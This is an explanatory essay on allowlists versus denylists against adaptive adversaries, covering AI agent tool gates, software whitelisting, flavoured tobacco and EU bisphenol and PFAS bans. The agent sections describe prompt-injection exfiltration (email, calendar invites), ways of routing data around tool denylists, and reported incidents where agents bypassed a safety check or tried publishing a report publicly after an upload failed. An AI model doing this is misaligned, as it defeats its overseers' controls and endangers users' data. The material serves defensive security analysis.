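# Allowlists and Denylists for AI Tools and Actions When the Other Side Adapts

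## What are allowlists and denylists, and how can each be evaded?

An allowlist permits only the items on it, while a denylist permits everything except the items on it. A wedding guest list is an allowlist, and a casino's list of barred gamblers is a denylist. Governments use both to control chemicals, drugs and food additives, and regulators usually call them positive and negative lists. Schools use them to filter websites, and computer administrators use them to decide which programs may run (the older terms in computing are whitelist and blacklist). More recently, developers have begun to use them to limit what AI systems may do.

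Allowlists and denylists differ in how they treat an item that no rule mentions. An allowlist blocks it, which is called default deny, while a denylist lets it through, which is called default allow. If an office has ten programs and wants to block three, it can list the seven good ones or the three bad ones, and the result is the same until an eleventh program turns up. The choice therefore matters most where the people, firms or machines under restriction can produce new items, especially if they do so because of the list.

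Either default can cause errors. A false block stops something legitimate, and a false pass admits something that should have been kept out. New items also face a listing delay, the time between their appearance and a decision to list them. During that delay, an allowlist blocks useful new items and a denylist lets harmful ones through.

### An agent with a calendar

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. A tool call is a single request to use a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only produces a structured request with the tool's name and the details. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may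 then make another request.

Those results can contain text from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to get text into something it reads. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to answer overnight email, and one message leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

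Suppose an agent may read its user's calendar but should not send data out, and its software offers four tools: read events, create an event, send email, and open a web page. A denylist might forbid sending email, and an allowlist might permit only reading events. Under the denylist, the agent could still send data out by putting it in the description of an event and inviting an outside address, or by opening a web address that contains the data, which would reach whoever runs the site. Neither list's author thought of these routes, so the denylist leaves them open, but the allowlist closes them because it blocks everything except reading events. The allowlist also keeps the agent from looking up a restaurant's opening hours, which is a false block.

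### The gate, the unit of matching and the person in between

A list has no effect without a gate, a point where the system checks each item against the list before letting it proceed. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes "complete mediation" among its principles of secure design, which means that the system must check every access to every object. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls for the same check on each request in agent systems.

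An agent's gate naturally belongs between the model's request and the software that carries it out, but one gate may not cover everything. With Anthropic's models, a developer's own program runs most tools and can inspect each call before running it. Anthropic's servers run some others, including web search, and may complete several searches before returning anything to the developer's program. A gate in that program therefore can't check individual searches, although the developer can decide whether to enable search at all.

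Each rule also has a unit of matching, which is what the gate checks. It can be a name, a structure, a class, an effect or a purpose. A rule for the calendar agent could match the tool ("calendar"), the call with its details ("create an event with no outside guests") or the effect ("anything that sends data out"). The user cares about the effect, which is by far the hardest to check.

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) describes several ways for an allowlist to identify computer programs, each with a drawback. A rule that allows everything in a folder will also allow any malicious file that someone puts there. A rule that allows everything from a publisher also allows the publisher's old versions, with their known security holes. The most exact identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the whole content of a file. But a security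 update changes a program's hash, and the updated program may not run until someone adds the new hash to the list.

The hash also shows how much a unit's usefulness depends on the type of list. If someone changes one character in a file, its hash no longer matches the one on the list. An allowlist then blocks the altered file, but a denylist lets it through, so the author of a banned program needs only a trivial edit to evade the denylist.

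Besides allowing or blocking an action, many systems can ask a person. Sedgewick and colleagues describe control programs with three settings for an item on neither list: block it, run it, or ask the user or an administrator. Asking seems like the obvious answer for the calendar agent, because a prompt would show the user that an invitation is about to go to a strange address, and the user would say no.

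Evidence suggests that people often approve dangerous actions when asked for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

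The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for its own automated reviewer. Even allowing generously for both, asking a person dozens of times a day seems close to default allow. People may do better with fewer, larger questions, since the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them.

### The case for default deny

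The classic argument for default deny is about mistakes. Saltzer set it out in 1974, and he and Schroeder revised it a year later under the name "fail-safe defaults", crediting the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. Their rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed the original page to a computer security class four decades later.

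Saltzer and Schroeder observe that the designers of a large system will not have thought hard enough about some objects, so access to those should be denied by default. They add that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block something, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that excludes tends to allow something, which may go unnoticed because people doing their normal work don't attempt what they aren't supposed to do. If the calendar agent's allowlist omits "read events", the user finds out on the first morning. If a denylist omits "create an event", everything appears to work, perhaps for years, until somebody uses an invitation to send data out.

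This seems right as far as it goes, but it covers overly broad permissions less well. An allowlist entry for "calendar tools", where whoever wrote it meant "read events", lets the invitation through as quietly as a gap in a denylist would. And a complaint that gets a wrong refusal corrected can just as easily lead someone to widen an entry.

Saltzer and Schroeder had a companion principle, least privilege, that every program should run with only the permissions its job needs. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) argues for applying the 1975 principles to agents, but agents are still some way from following them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whether or not the task calls for them. An allowlist that includes every tool blocks none of them, even if the default is to deny. Least privilege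 is hard to apply to agents partly because an ordinary program has a known job, so someone can write down what it needs, while a user can ask a language model to do almost any job.

The argument also says nothing directly about an opponent who studies the rules, which calls for a separate, more formal comparison.

### Four ways past a list

**Reformulation** means changing an item so that it no longer matches a ban but keeps the effect the ban was meant to stop. California banned the sale of most flavoured tobacco, including menthol cigarettes, from 21 December 2022. *From cool to non-cool* (Jabba, Erythropel and colleagues, 2026) reports that tobacco companies introduced "non-menthol" cigarettes in very similar packs that same month. Some contained WS-3, an odourless synthetic chemical that cools the mouth and throat much as menthol does. State regulators called this a violation, but R.J.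 Reynolds, which makes Newport, went to court to argue that such cigarettes had no characterising flavour.

Legislators responded by adding cooling sensations to the definition of a flavour, which brought the rule closer to matching on effect. The new definition had the intended effect on the chemistry. Green-box Newports contained 1.26 milligrams of WS-3 each in 2023, but Jabba and colleagues found no menthol and none of the major commercial coolants in those on sale in 2025, which still came in the green box.

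The same law also changed the default. Under the California Attorney General's *Unflavored Tobacco List Regulations*, the state keeps a list of products that count as unflavoured, and officers may seize the rest. A covered product missing from the list is flavoured by definition, according to the California Department of Public Health's guidance for retailers, *California Prohibits the Sale of Flavored Tobacco Products*. The state can therefore act against a product with a new coolant without identifying the coolant first.

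Reformulation is mainly a problem for denylists, because each variant is a new item that the list doesn't mention. A denylist admits such items, while an allowlist refuses them. In the calendar case, a rule against outgoing messages that contain the text of an event would miss the same event translated into French. An allowlist is vulnerable when its entries cover whole classes of items, or when the maker of a variant can get it approved.

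**Misuse of an allowed item** means using something the list permits to get a forbidden effect. Fortune (2019) reported that pupils whose schools block chat sites were messaging each other in shared Google Docs. The school can hardly remove Docs, because the class needs it for lessons. This is the characteristic weakness of an allowlist, which controls which items are permitted but not how people use them. The same method works against a denylist, but people seldom need it there because easier ones are usually available. An agent that is allowed to create calendar events can be misused in the same way. *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* (SecurityWeek) described a flaw, since fixed, that let a planted invitation make Google's assistant copy private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read.

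**Relabelling** means presenting an item as permitted, or as outside the rules, without changing what it does. Sedgewick and colleagues give the example of an attacker who names a malicious file after a common harmless one. Both kinds of list are vulnerable when they match items by something the other side controls, such as a name. A denylist is easier to evade this way, because a false label only has to differ from the banned ones, while against an allowlist it has to imitate a particular permitted one. For the calendar agent, an outside supplier could offer a tool named "read events" that also copies every event to the supplier's server. An allowlist of tool names would let it run.

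**Leaving the supervised channel** means moving the activity somewhere the gate does not cover. US securities rules require financial firms to keep records of business messages, but for years staff at many firms sent them from their own phones. *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) mentions iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal, and notes that senior managers exchanged off-channel messages with the junior employees they supervised. In January 2025 alone, twelve firms agreed to pay a combined $63 million, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*.

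Neither kind of list can stop an action that is never checked against it. If the calendar agent can also write and run small programs, one of those programs might open its own connection to the internet, and the rules about the four tools would never apply. The remedy is complete mediation, which means checking every action the agent takes.

### Who is doing the adapting

A fixed adversary, such as an old computer virus that still circulates, makes the same attempt whatever the list contains. An adaptive adversary learns how the list works and chooses its next attempt accordingly. People who write prompt injections have adapted in this way. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as inserting direct orders to AI agents into a Wikipedia article. As models got better at ignoring these, attackers turned to messages that read like ordinary office email. One from 2025, disguised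 as a follow-up about restructuring papers, worked in half of the trials with a particular user request. A denylist of known attack phrases might catch all of the direct orders and none of the office email, so its success against past attacks is weak evidence that it will stop future ones.

Companies that operate openly can adapt to restrictions, just as attackers do. R.J. Reynolds has an address, a published list of ingredients and lawyers who argue its case openly, and it removed coolants once the law plainly covered them. A firm like that wants to go on selling, so it tends to look for the nearest product it can defend as lawful, and it takes fines and seizures seriously. An anonymous attacker on the internet has much less to lose from a failed attempt and can often keep trying.

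An agent may also get around the rules because it is trying to finish its work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own, which the company said it was not then seeing in practice. In one incident that involved no attacker, a safety check stopped an agent's attempt to release some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, also without an attacker, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated reviewer blocked it. Similarly, if the calendar agent were asked to tell a client about a meeting and found email closed, it might put the message into an invitation, and at the gate that call could look the same as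 one an attacker had planted.

An agent of this kind can also learn from being stopped. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for each refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and turns to a person. Allowlists and denylists have no such limit built in, and without one an agent can keep trying variants until something passes.

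## In theory, which list holds up better against someone who adapts?

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default deny is about designers' accidental mistakes. An opponent who studies the list looks for those mistakes, and a simple model helps show how much difference that makes.

U is the set of all possible items. Depending on the field, it might contain every chemical, every program or every tool call an agent could make. H is the subset of harmful items. The harmful items that get past a denylist D are the ones it doesn't name, H \ D. The harmful items that get past an allowlist A are the ones somebody put on it without recognising them as harmful, H ∩ A.

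If U is finite and everyone knows all its members, the choice makes no difference to security. Anyone with a denylist can turn it into an allowlist by listing everything it leaves out, A = U \ D. Then H ∩ A = H \ D, and no attacker can do better against one list than against the other. Linux comes close to this case because it offers programs only about 300 system calls, the requests through which a program gets memory, files and other services. Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook (2010), in *Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*, describe systrace, a tool that checks a program's calls against an allowlist. If such a list named only the calls, a denylist of all the other calls would refuse the same ones.

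The two lists stop being equivalent when U gains an item that neither author knew about, because the denylist allows it and the allowlist blocks it. Adding each new item to the allowlist as it appears would restore the equivalence, but that amounts to allowing new items by default. An attacker who can create new items will therefore prefer to face a denylist, while one limited to existing items may not care.

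### Nineteen out of twenty

Suppose an agent's software offers 1,000 actions, twenty of which can send customer records outside the firm, and a denylist names nineteen of those twenty. In a test where an attacker picks one of the twenty at random and tries it once, the list would stop the attempt 95% of the time.

An attacker who can keep trying will get through. Trying the twenty in turn takes ten or eleven tries on average and at most twenty. Even someone who picks at random without remembering past tries has a better than even chance of getting through within fourteen. If the firm publishes the list, one try is enough. The 95% therefore depends on how the attacker chooses as well as on how good the list is.

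Suppose an allowlist of 50 actions replaces the denylist, and one of the twenty harmful actions is on it. The allowlist also stops 95% of random attempts and fails against a persistent attacker in the same way, but it is much easier to repair.

| | Denylist of 19 | Allowlist of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through | 1 | 1 |
| Legitimate actions refused | 0 | 931 |
| Permitted actions to inspect for the mistake | 981 | 50 |

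At half an hour per action, an auditor can check the 50 actions on the allowlist in 25 hours and remove the bad one. Finding the missing entry on the denylist could mean checking 981 actions, which would take about 490 hours. The audited allowlist also stays free of bad actions when the software gains its 1,001st action, but with the denylist somebody has to check the new action. However, the allowlist also refuses 931 legitimate actions, which may hardly matter if nobody uses them but may make the allowlist impractical if people do.

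The example assumes that the gate sees every action, that no action can pass under a false label, that the auditor recognises harm on sight, and that the attacker can't get anything added to the list. It also assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty. If the gate shut attackers out after three refusals, one who didn't know which action was missing from the denylist would get through only 15% of the time. Seven accounts with pooled results would make success certain again.

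The most doubtful assumption is that each action is harmful or harmless by itself. Reading a customer's file may be fine, and so may posting a comment on a public page, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Fifty actions make 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 sequences of three, so an audit of single actions misses most of what an agent can do by combining them. The problem is larger for the denylist, whose 981 permitted actions make about 962,000 pairs, but even the allowlist is no longer something a person can check in a week.

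### Arrivals and delays

The length of the listing delay determines how many new items are in limbo at any moment:

items not yet listed = rate of arrival × listing delay

If makers release 50 harmful products a year and a regulator takes two years to ban each one, about 100 of them are legally on sale at any time. An allowlist delays useful products instead. With 50 developed a year and a two-year approval process, about 100 are waiting at any time.

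The formula assumes steady rates. If the regulator can decide only 40 cases a year while 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every year. This backlog leaves more harmful products on sale under a denylist and delays useful ones longer under an allowlist.

The assumption that the arrival rate doesn't depend on the delay also fails when the opponent adapts. Suppose the regulator halves its delay to one year. If makers carry on as before, the number of unlisted harmful products falls from 100 to 50. But if they respond by releasing replacements twice as fast, it returns to 100. Allowlists can also change behavior, because inventors who expect a two-year wait may decide not to apply. The queue then undercounts the products that the list keeps off the market.

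### Rare attacks and common refusals

Attacks are usually rare compared with ordinary use, so even a low rate of false blocks can mean that most refusals are mistakes. If a system handles 10,000 legitimate calls and 10 harmful ones a day, a list that wrongly refuses 4% of legitimate calls blocks 400 of them. Even if it also blocks all 10 harmful calls, only about one refusal in 41 is correct. For half of the refusals to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

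Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied it to a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, which is a good rate by published standards, would raise about 442,000 false alarms an hour on that network. If each analyst handled twelve alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Counting packets makes the problem look as bad as possible, and Erbacher accepts that it would look less severe if whole connections were counted instead.

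Default deny tends to suffer more from this than default allow. Kim, Bentley and colleagues (2008) describe the same trade-off between two kinds of intrusion detector in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*. Detectors that look for known attacks raise few false alarms but miss new or disguised ones. Detectors that flag any departure from normal behaviour can catch new attacks but raise many false alarms, because normal behaviour keeps changing.

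One advantage of an exact allowlist over a statistical detector is that many of its false blocks share a few causes. If three missing tools account for 300 of 400 refused calls, adding those tools to the list prevents most of the refusals. But each addition also has to pass an audit, and a tired administrator who sees forty harmless refusals for every harmful one has good reason to stop looking closely.

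### Lists of fragments

Real lists often can't name every item. Esponda, Forrest and Helman (2004) compared "positive detection", which stores patterns of normal behaviour, with "negative detection", which stores patterns of abnormal behaviour. Problems of realistic size have too many possible patterns to store exactly in either form, so both approaches have to match on parts of a pattern. The paper compares how many stored patterns each approach needs to cover as much as possible.

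Matching on parts creates a gap whether the default is to allow or to block. Suppose an agent normally does two jobs. In one it opens a customer file, summarises it and saves the summary. In the other it opens the day's news, summarises it and emails the summary to a partner firm. "Open customer file, summarise" and "summarise, email to partner" are then both normal pairs of steps. A rule that checks only neighbouring pairs will therefore let the agent open a customer file, summarise it and email the summary to the partner, although nobody has ever approved that sequence. This happens with an allowlist of the pairs seen in normal work and with a denylist of all the other pairs. Esponda and colleagues call the full set of sequences that can be pieced together from normal fragments the crossover closure.

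The two forms can still differ greatly in length. With 100 possible steps, there are 10,000 ordered pairs. If normal work uses 300 of them, the allowlist has 300 entries and the equivalent denylist has 9,700. Kim and Bentley, who co-wrote the immune-system review, had run into an extreme case of this. They generated random patterns, threw out any that matched normal traffic, and kept the rest as detectors of abnormal traffic. Using about twenty minutes of network data with 33 attributes per connection, they detected less than 16% of each attack. They estimated that reaching 80% would take 600 million detectors and 1,429 years of computing. Other researchers replied that the matching rule might be to blame, which seems fair, since a different rule would change the numbers enormously.

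Both forms start from a sample of normal behaviour and treat the rest as suspect, so both amount to default deny, and neither is quite a denylist in the ordinary sense. The theory compares two ways of storing the same decision, and it doesn't include an opponent who picks sequences to fit the gap.

### How many tries does evasion take?

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) models an attacker trying to get past a filter. The attacker has an ideal item, such as the most persuasive version of a spam message, and each change to it makes it less useful to the attacker. The attacker knows one item that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others to see whether they pass. The aim is to find the most useful item that passes. Lowd and Meek count the task as feasible if the number of submissions grows as a polynomial in the number of features, and as infeasible if it grows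 exponentially, so that each added feature multiplies the work.

One of their examples is in effect an allowlist with two entries. Items have n yes-or-no features, and the filter passes only two of the 2ⁿ combinations. An attacker who knows one of these but would prefer the other can find it only by a lucky guess or by exhaustive search, which with 40 features means about a trillion combinations. A filter that blocks a single pattern is much easier to work out. If it blocks every message that mentions a prize, contains a link and comes from an unknown sender, the attacker can take a blocked message, change one feature at a time, and note which changes let it through. With 40 features, this takes 40 tries.

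The same method can also work against an allowlist, so this result doesn't prove that allowlists win. If a filter passes every message that comes from inside the company and has no attachment, an attacker can start from a message that passes and again find the rule in 40 tries. The two-entry list is hard to search because its entries follow no simple pattern and the attacker doesn't know either of them. Many real allowlists are public or easy to guess. For example, a pupil can easily find out that the school permits Google Docs.

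Lowd and Meek also simulated attacks on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove ordinary English words. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, and more than half of the attacks needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's classification. A program can send 9,000 messages much more easily than a person can. The filters did not change during the attacks, so the results don't show how such an attack would fare against a filter that keeps changing.

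Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended this work to filters with curved boundaries in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. They treat each item as a point in space, with one dimension per feature, and require either the blocked region or the passed region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A filter that blocks everything close to one known attack has a convex blocked region, rather like a denylist with one broad entry. A filter that passes only what is close to typical behaviour has a convex passed region, rather like an allowlist with one broad entry.

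Which region is convex affects how hard a filter is to evade, but which filter is harder depends on how the attacker measures the size of its changes. Suppose first that the attacker adds up the changes to each feature. With D features and L steps of binary search to reach the desired precision, evading a convex blocked region takes on the order of L + √L × D tries. For a convex passed region, Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method that takes on the order of D⁵ tries, leaving out logarithmic factors. With 100 features and nine search steps, and ignoring constants, that is about 300 tries against 10 billion. The filter with the convex passed region, which is the allowlist-like one, looks far stronger, but these figures are only for two particular methods, and someone may find a faster one.

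If changes are measured by straight-line distance instead, the order reverses. The method for a convex passed region still takes a polynomial number of tries, but for a convex blocked region every method needs exponentially many in the worst case. With 100 features, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound is about 1.3 million tries to get within twice the minimum distance, and about 10³⁷ to get within 10% of it. This bound applies to finding a nearly optimal disguise. The attacker in the model already has something that passes, and doesn't need to search if that is good enough.

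The theorems don't favour either default in general. They also assume a fixed filter and an attacker who knows which features it uses and can submit any point in the feature space, whereas a real attacker has to send an actual email or program. Most allowlists and denylists are lists of separate names, which usually have no convex region on either side.

### When a disguise has a price

Disguising an item takes resources, even for an attacker who knows the rule perfectly. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting items, and a Contestant, who reads the rule and may then alter an item at some loss of payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will alter an item to turn a rejection into an acceptance if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 2. The Jury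 scores a point if its decision is correct for the item as it was before any alteration.

In their running example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents will buy books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 50 more to get a place. The school should then require 150, which the homes it wants can reach and the others can't. Hardt and colleagues prove that such a threshold is the best possible rule when costs are "separable", which in the simplest case means that each state has a price and moving up costs the difference. They also give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal threshold from examples. The Jury's score doesn't count the burden on honest people, such as a family with 110 books that now has to buy 40 more.

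*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they make changing between any two items free in at least one direction. But Hardt and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard even when costs behave like ordinary distances, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from that result and studies rules that are only locally optimal.

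None of these papers compares allowlists with denylists, but the game can be applied to both. The Contestant moves to whichever accepted item within reach takes the least effort, and removing accepted items can't reduce that effort. In this model, then, an allowlist that permits only part of what a denylist permits is never easier to evade, though it may be no harder. If the allowlist still includes a general-purpose command line that can do whatever the attacker wants, removing 900 other actions doesn't make evasion any harder.

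The same reasoning shows how a denylist can hold. A spammer can easily change the number of words in a message, but can't sell anything with it after removing the link. Hardt and colleagues built a rule around rough estimates of how hard such features are to change, and tested it on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. About half the reviews were spam. The rule beat a standard classifier once they simulated even a small amount of gaming, and it still did when they deliberately made the estimates wrong. This is weak evidence about real spammers because the gaming was simulated, but a ban seems likely to last longer if it covers something the other side can't give up.

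### When should each list win?

The value of an allowlist depends on how far attackers have adapted. In the earlier example, a system receives 10,000 legitimate and 10 harmful calls a day. Suppose a denylist stops nine of the ten harmful calls and refuses no legitimate ones, while an allowlist stops all ten but refuses 400 legitimate calls. Before attackers find the gap in the denylist, the allowlist prevents one extra harmful call a day, so it is worth having only if that call does more damage than 400 false blocks. Once all the attackers use the gap, the allowlist prevents ten extra harmful calls a day, and the break-even point falls to 40 false blocks per harmful call. If they then send 100 harmful calls a day, it falls to four false blocks per harmful call.

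A denylist should do better where the set of possible items is small or changes slowly, where the regulator can ban harmful items as fast as their makers replace them, or where the ban covers a feature the attacker needs. Anything that makes failed attempts hurt the attacker also helps, such as fines, lost accounts or a limit on attempts. A denylist also suits cases where legitimate users need a wide and unpredictable range of items and a single harmful item does limited damage.

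An allowlist should do better than a denylist when attackers can easily create new variants and keep trying them with little effort or risk, and when legitimate users need only a short, fairly stable set of items. Its entries have to be narrow enough for someone to audit, both individually and in combination, and the people who approve new entries have to be harder to fool than the check that enforces the list. If one permitted item can do almost anything, an attacker needs only that item, even if the list is short.

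## Why do banned industrial chemicals return as close relatives?

In the European Union, firms may sell most industrial chemicals until an authority restricts them. This is effectively a denylist, and it should be easy to get around because chemical makers can produce an almost endless number of new substances.

Manufacturers usually get around a ban by reformulating. The ban names a substance because of some hazard, but the manufacturer still needs something that does the same job in the same equipment at a similar price. The likeliest candidate is a molecule with nearly the same structure, and the part of a molecule that does the job is often the part that causes the harm. When the replacement turns out to be about as bad as the original, scientists call it regrettable substitution. They have documented it for cleaning solvents, plasticisers and flame retardants, among others.

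### From BPA to BPS

Till receipts are usually printed on thermal paper, which needs no ink. Its coating contains a dye and a developer, a chemical that reacts with the dye and darkens it when a print head heats them. For years the usual developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers also use in food can linings and hard plastic bottles. BPA may damage fertility, and EU authorities have identified it as an endocrine disruptor, a substance that interferes with hormones.

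In 2014 France proposed restricting BPA in thermal paper, mainly to protect cashiers. The European Commission agreed in 2016, and since 2 January 2020 the EU has banned the sale of thermal paper containing 0.02% or more BPA by weight. The rule was narrow, since thermal paper accounted for only 0.2% of the BPA used in the EU, according to ANSES, the French agency that prepared the proposal.

Bisphenol S (BPS) was the obvious replacement for bisphenol A (BPA). Both molecules consist of two phenol rings joined by a bridge, and only the bridge differs. BPS therefore develops the dye much as BPA does, but a rule that names BPA doesn't cover it.

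The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) followed the switch year by year. These figures, in thousands of tonnes of thermal paper sold in the EU, come from ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020):

| Developer in the paper | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 247 | 237 | 136 | 0 |
| BPS | 64 | 104 | 187 | 307 |
| Others | 115 | 150 | 154 | 199 |

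Sales of BPA paper hardly changed for four years, then fell by 43% in the last year before the ban. Sales of BPS paper made up most of the difference. The combined weight of BPA and BPS in thermal paper sold in the EU barely fell, from 4,303 tonnes in 2014 to 4,264 tonnes in 2019.

The 2022 column is a forecast that assumes three quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to BPS, which the industry's trade association considered likely because BPS was cheap and available. Some of the earlier figures are also estimates, because ECHA had to assume which developers were in imported paper. The "others" include some bisphenols too, since three of the alternatives that ECHA describes (D-8, D-90 and TG-SA) are bisphenol substances.

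Regulators had doubts about BPS from the start. They scheduled it for evaluation as a suspected endocrine disruptor in 2014, the year of the French proposal, and in 2019 Belgium proposed classifying it as toxic to reproduction. *Harmful BPA replacements contaminate store receipts*, by the American campaign group EWG, describes strong and growing evidence that BPS disrupts hormones and harms reproduction, development, metabolism and the heart, but only preliminary evidence about cancer and asthma. This evidence makes BPS a poor substitute for BPA, but it doesn't show that cashiers face exactly the same risk from BPS receipts as they did from BPA ones.

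American shops made the same switch with much less legal pressure. In an interview with Healio (2023), an author of a survey of US receipts said that the share containing BPA or BPS had fallen from 93% in 2017 to 80% in 2022, and that BPS had mostly replaced BPA at large retailers. The author attributed this to press coverage, some regulation, and heavy marketing of BPS paper as "BPA-free". The label was accurate, but a shop that buys paper by that label is using a denylist with one entry, with the same gap as the EU's.

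### Banning the hazardous bisphenols together

The EU took a broader approach to food packaging. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) covers BPA and other bisphenols that the EU has classified as having specific hazardous properties. The ban took effect on 20 January 2025. It applies from 20 July 2026 to products without an exemption, according to *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols in materials and articles* by INERIS, a French public institute.

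Under this rule, a can maker gains nothing by switching from BPA to another bisphenol that is already classified. But it might still switch to an unclassified one, if other food-contact rules permit it. The listing delay remains because somebody still has to test and classify each new bisphenol, but it is less of a problem now that classification brings a substance under the ban without a new law.

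A rule that covered every bisphenol by its structure would close that gap too. Washington State proposed one for receipts in early 2023, according to the Ecology Center (2023), the environmental group that ran the US survey. Such a ban still depends on knowing what is in the paper. The Ecology Center found a developer, NKK-1304, that scientists had apparently never reported in thermal paper, and could identify it only by searching patent applications.

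### PFAS and the ban on a whole class

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a much larger family. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, which makes them useful in rain jackets, frying pans, medical devices and microchip factories. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so stable that the chemicals hardly break down in nature, which is why they are called "forever chemicals". Studies have linked some of them to cancer and reduced fertility. The durability that manufacturers want also makes these chemicals accumulate, so a close relative is likely to cause at least some of the same problems.

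PFOA is the best-known example. Manufacturers long used this eight-carbon PFAS to make PTFE, the non-stick coating on pans. The EU's ban on PFOA took effect in July 2020, with some exemptions. By then the American company Chemours was using a six-carbon relative known as GenX, which EU authorities had identified as a substance of very high concern in 2019.

At the present pace, regulators cannot get through the PFAS family one chemical at a time. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that restricting one PFAS takes five years on average and that firms often replace a restricted PFAS with another already on the market. It counts about 10,000 PFAS in existence and more than 1,400 in production and use. If officials handled twenty at a time, those 1,400 alone would take 350 years.

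In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed restricting the entire class of PFAS. According to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026), the proposal covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified kind, apart from a few subgroups that degrade fully. A manufacturer can lengthen, shorten or branch the carbon chain, and the result is still a PFAS. This is about the best a denylist can do against reformulation, because to escape the definition the manufacturer has to give up the fluorinated carbon that made the substance useful.

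The proposal is not yet law. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation by the count in Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). The Commission must now draft the restriction and put it to a vote of member states. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027, but in National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026), the law firm Keller and Heckman expected publication only in 2029 or 2030.

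In the meantime, the broad proposal seems to have displaced narrower ones. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU had started no new PFAS restriction procedures since the five countries made their proposal. A proposed class ban can thus lengthen the listing delay for every member of the class, including those everyone agrees are dangerous.

The National Law Review article says most of the exemptions would last 13.5 years from publication, into the 2040s. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) says the committee also wants a temporary exemption for all uses in eight sectors it didn't assess in detail, including printing, machinery, explosives and the military. The committee expects other uses to need exemptions too, but it lacked the data to specify them.

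With such exemptions, the proposal would work as an allowlist inside a denylist. A PFAS invented in 2035 would be illegal unless its use was on the exempt list. But each entry on that list names a use, which can cover many substances. The committee's draft opinion recommended widening the transport exemption from fluoropolymers, the plastics among the PFAS, to all PFAS. A car-parts maker could then replace one PFAS with a more harmful one without violating this restriction.

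### What industry says against a class ban

Manufacturers argue that PFAS are critical for semiconductors, batteries and medicines, according to EUobserver's *Listen*. UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow PFAS regulation* reports that an industry association wants the EU to ban only compounds with a proven, uncontrolled risk. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits partly agreed, judging that a full ban with a short transition would probably be disproportionate because several uses have no good alternative yet, according to Mondaq's *PFAS In The EU* (2026).

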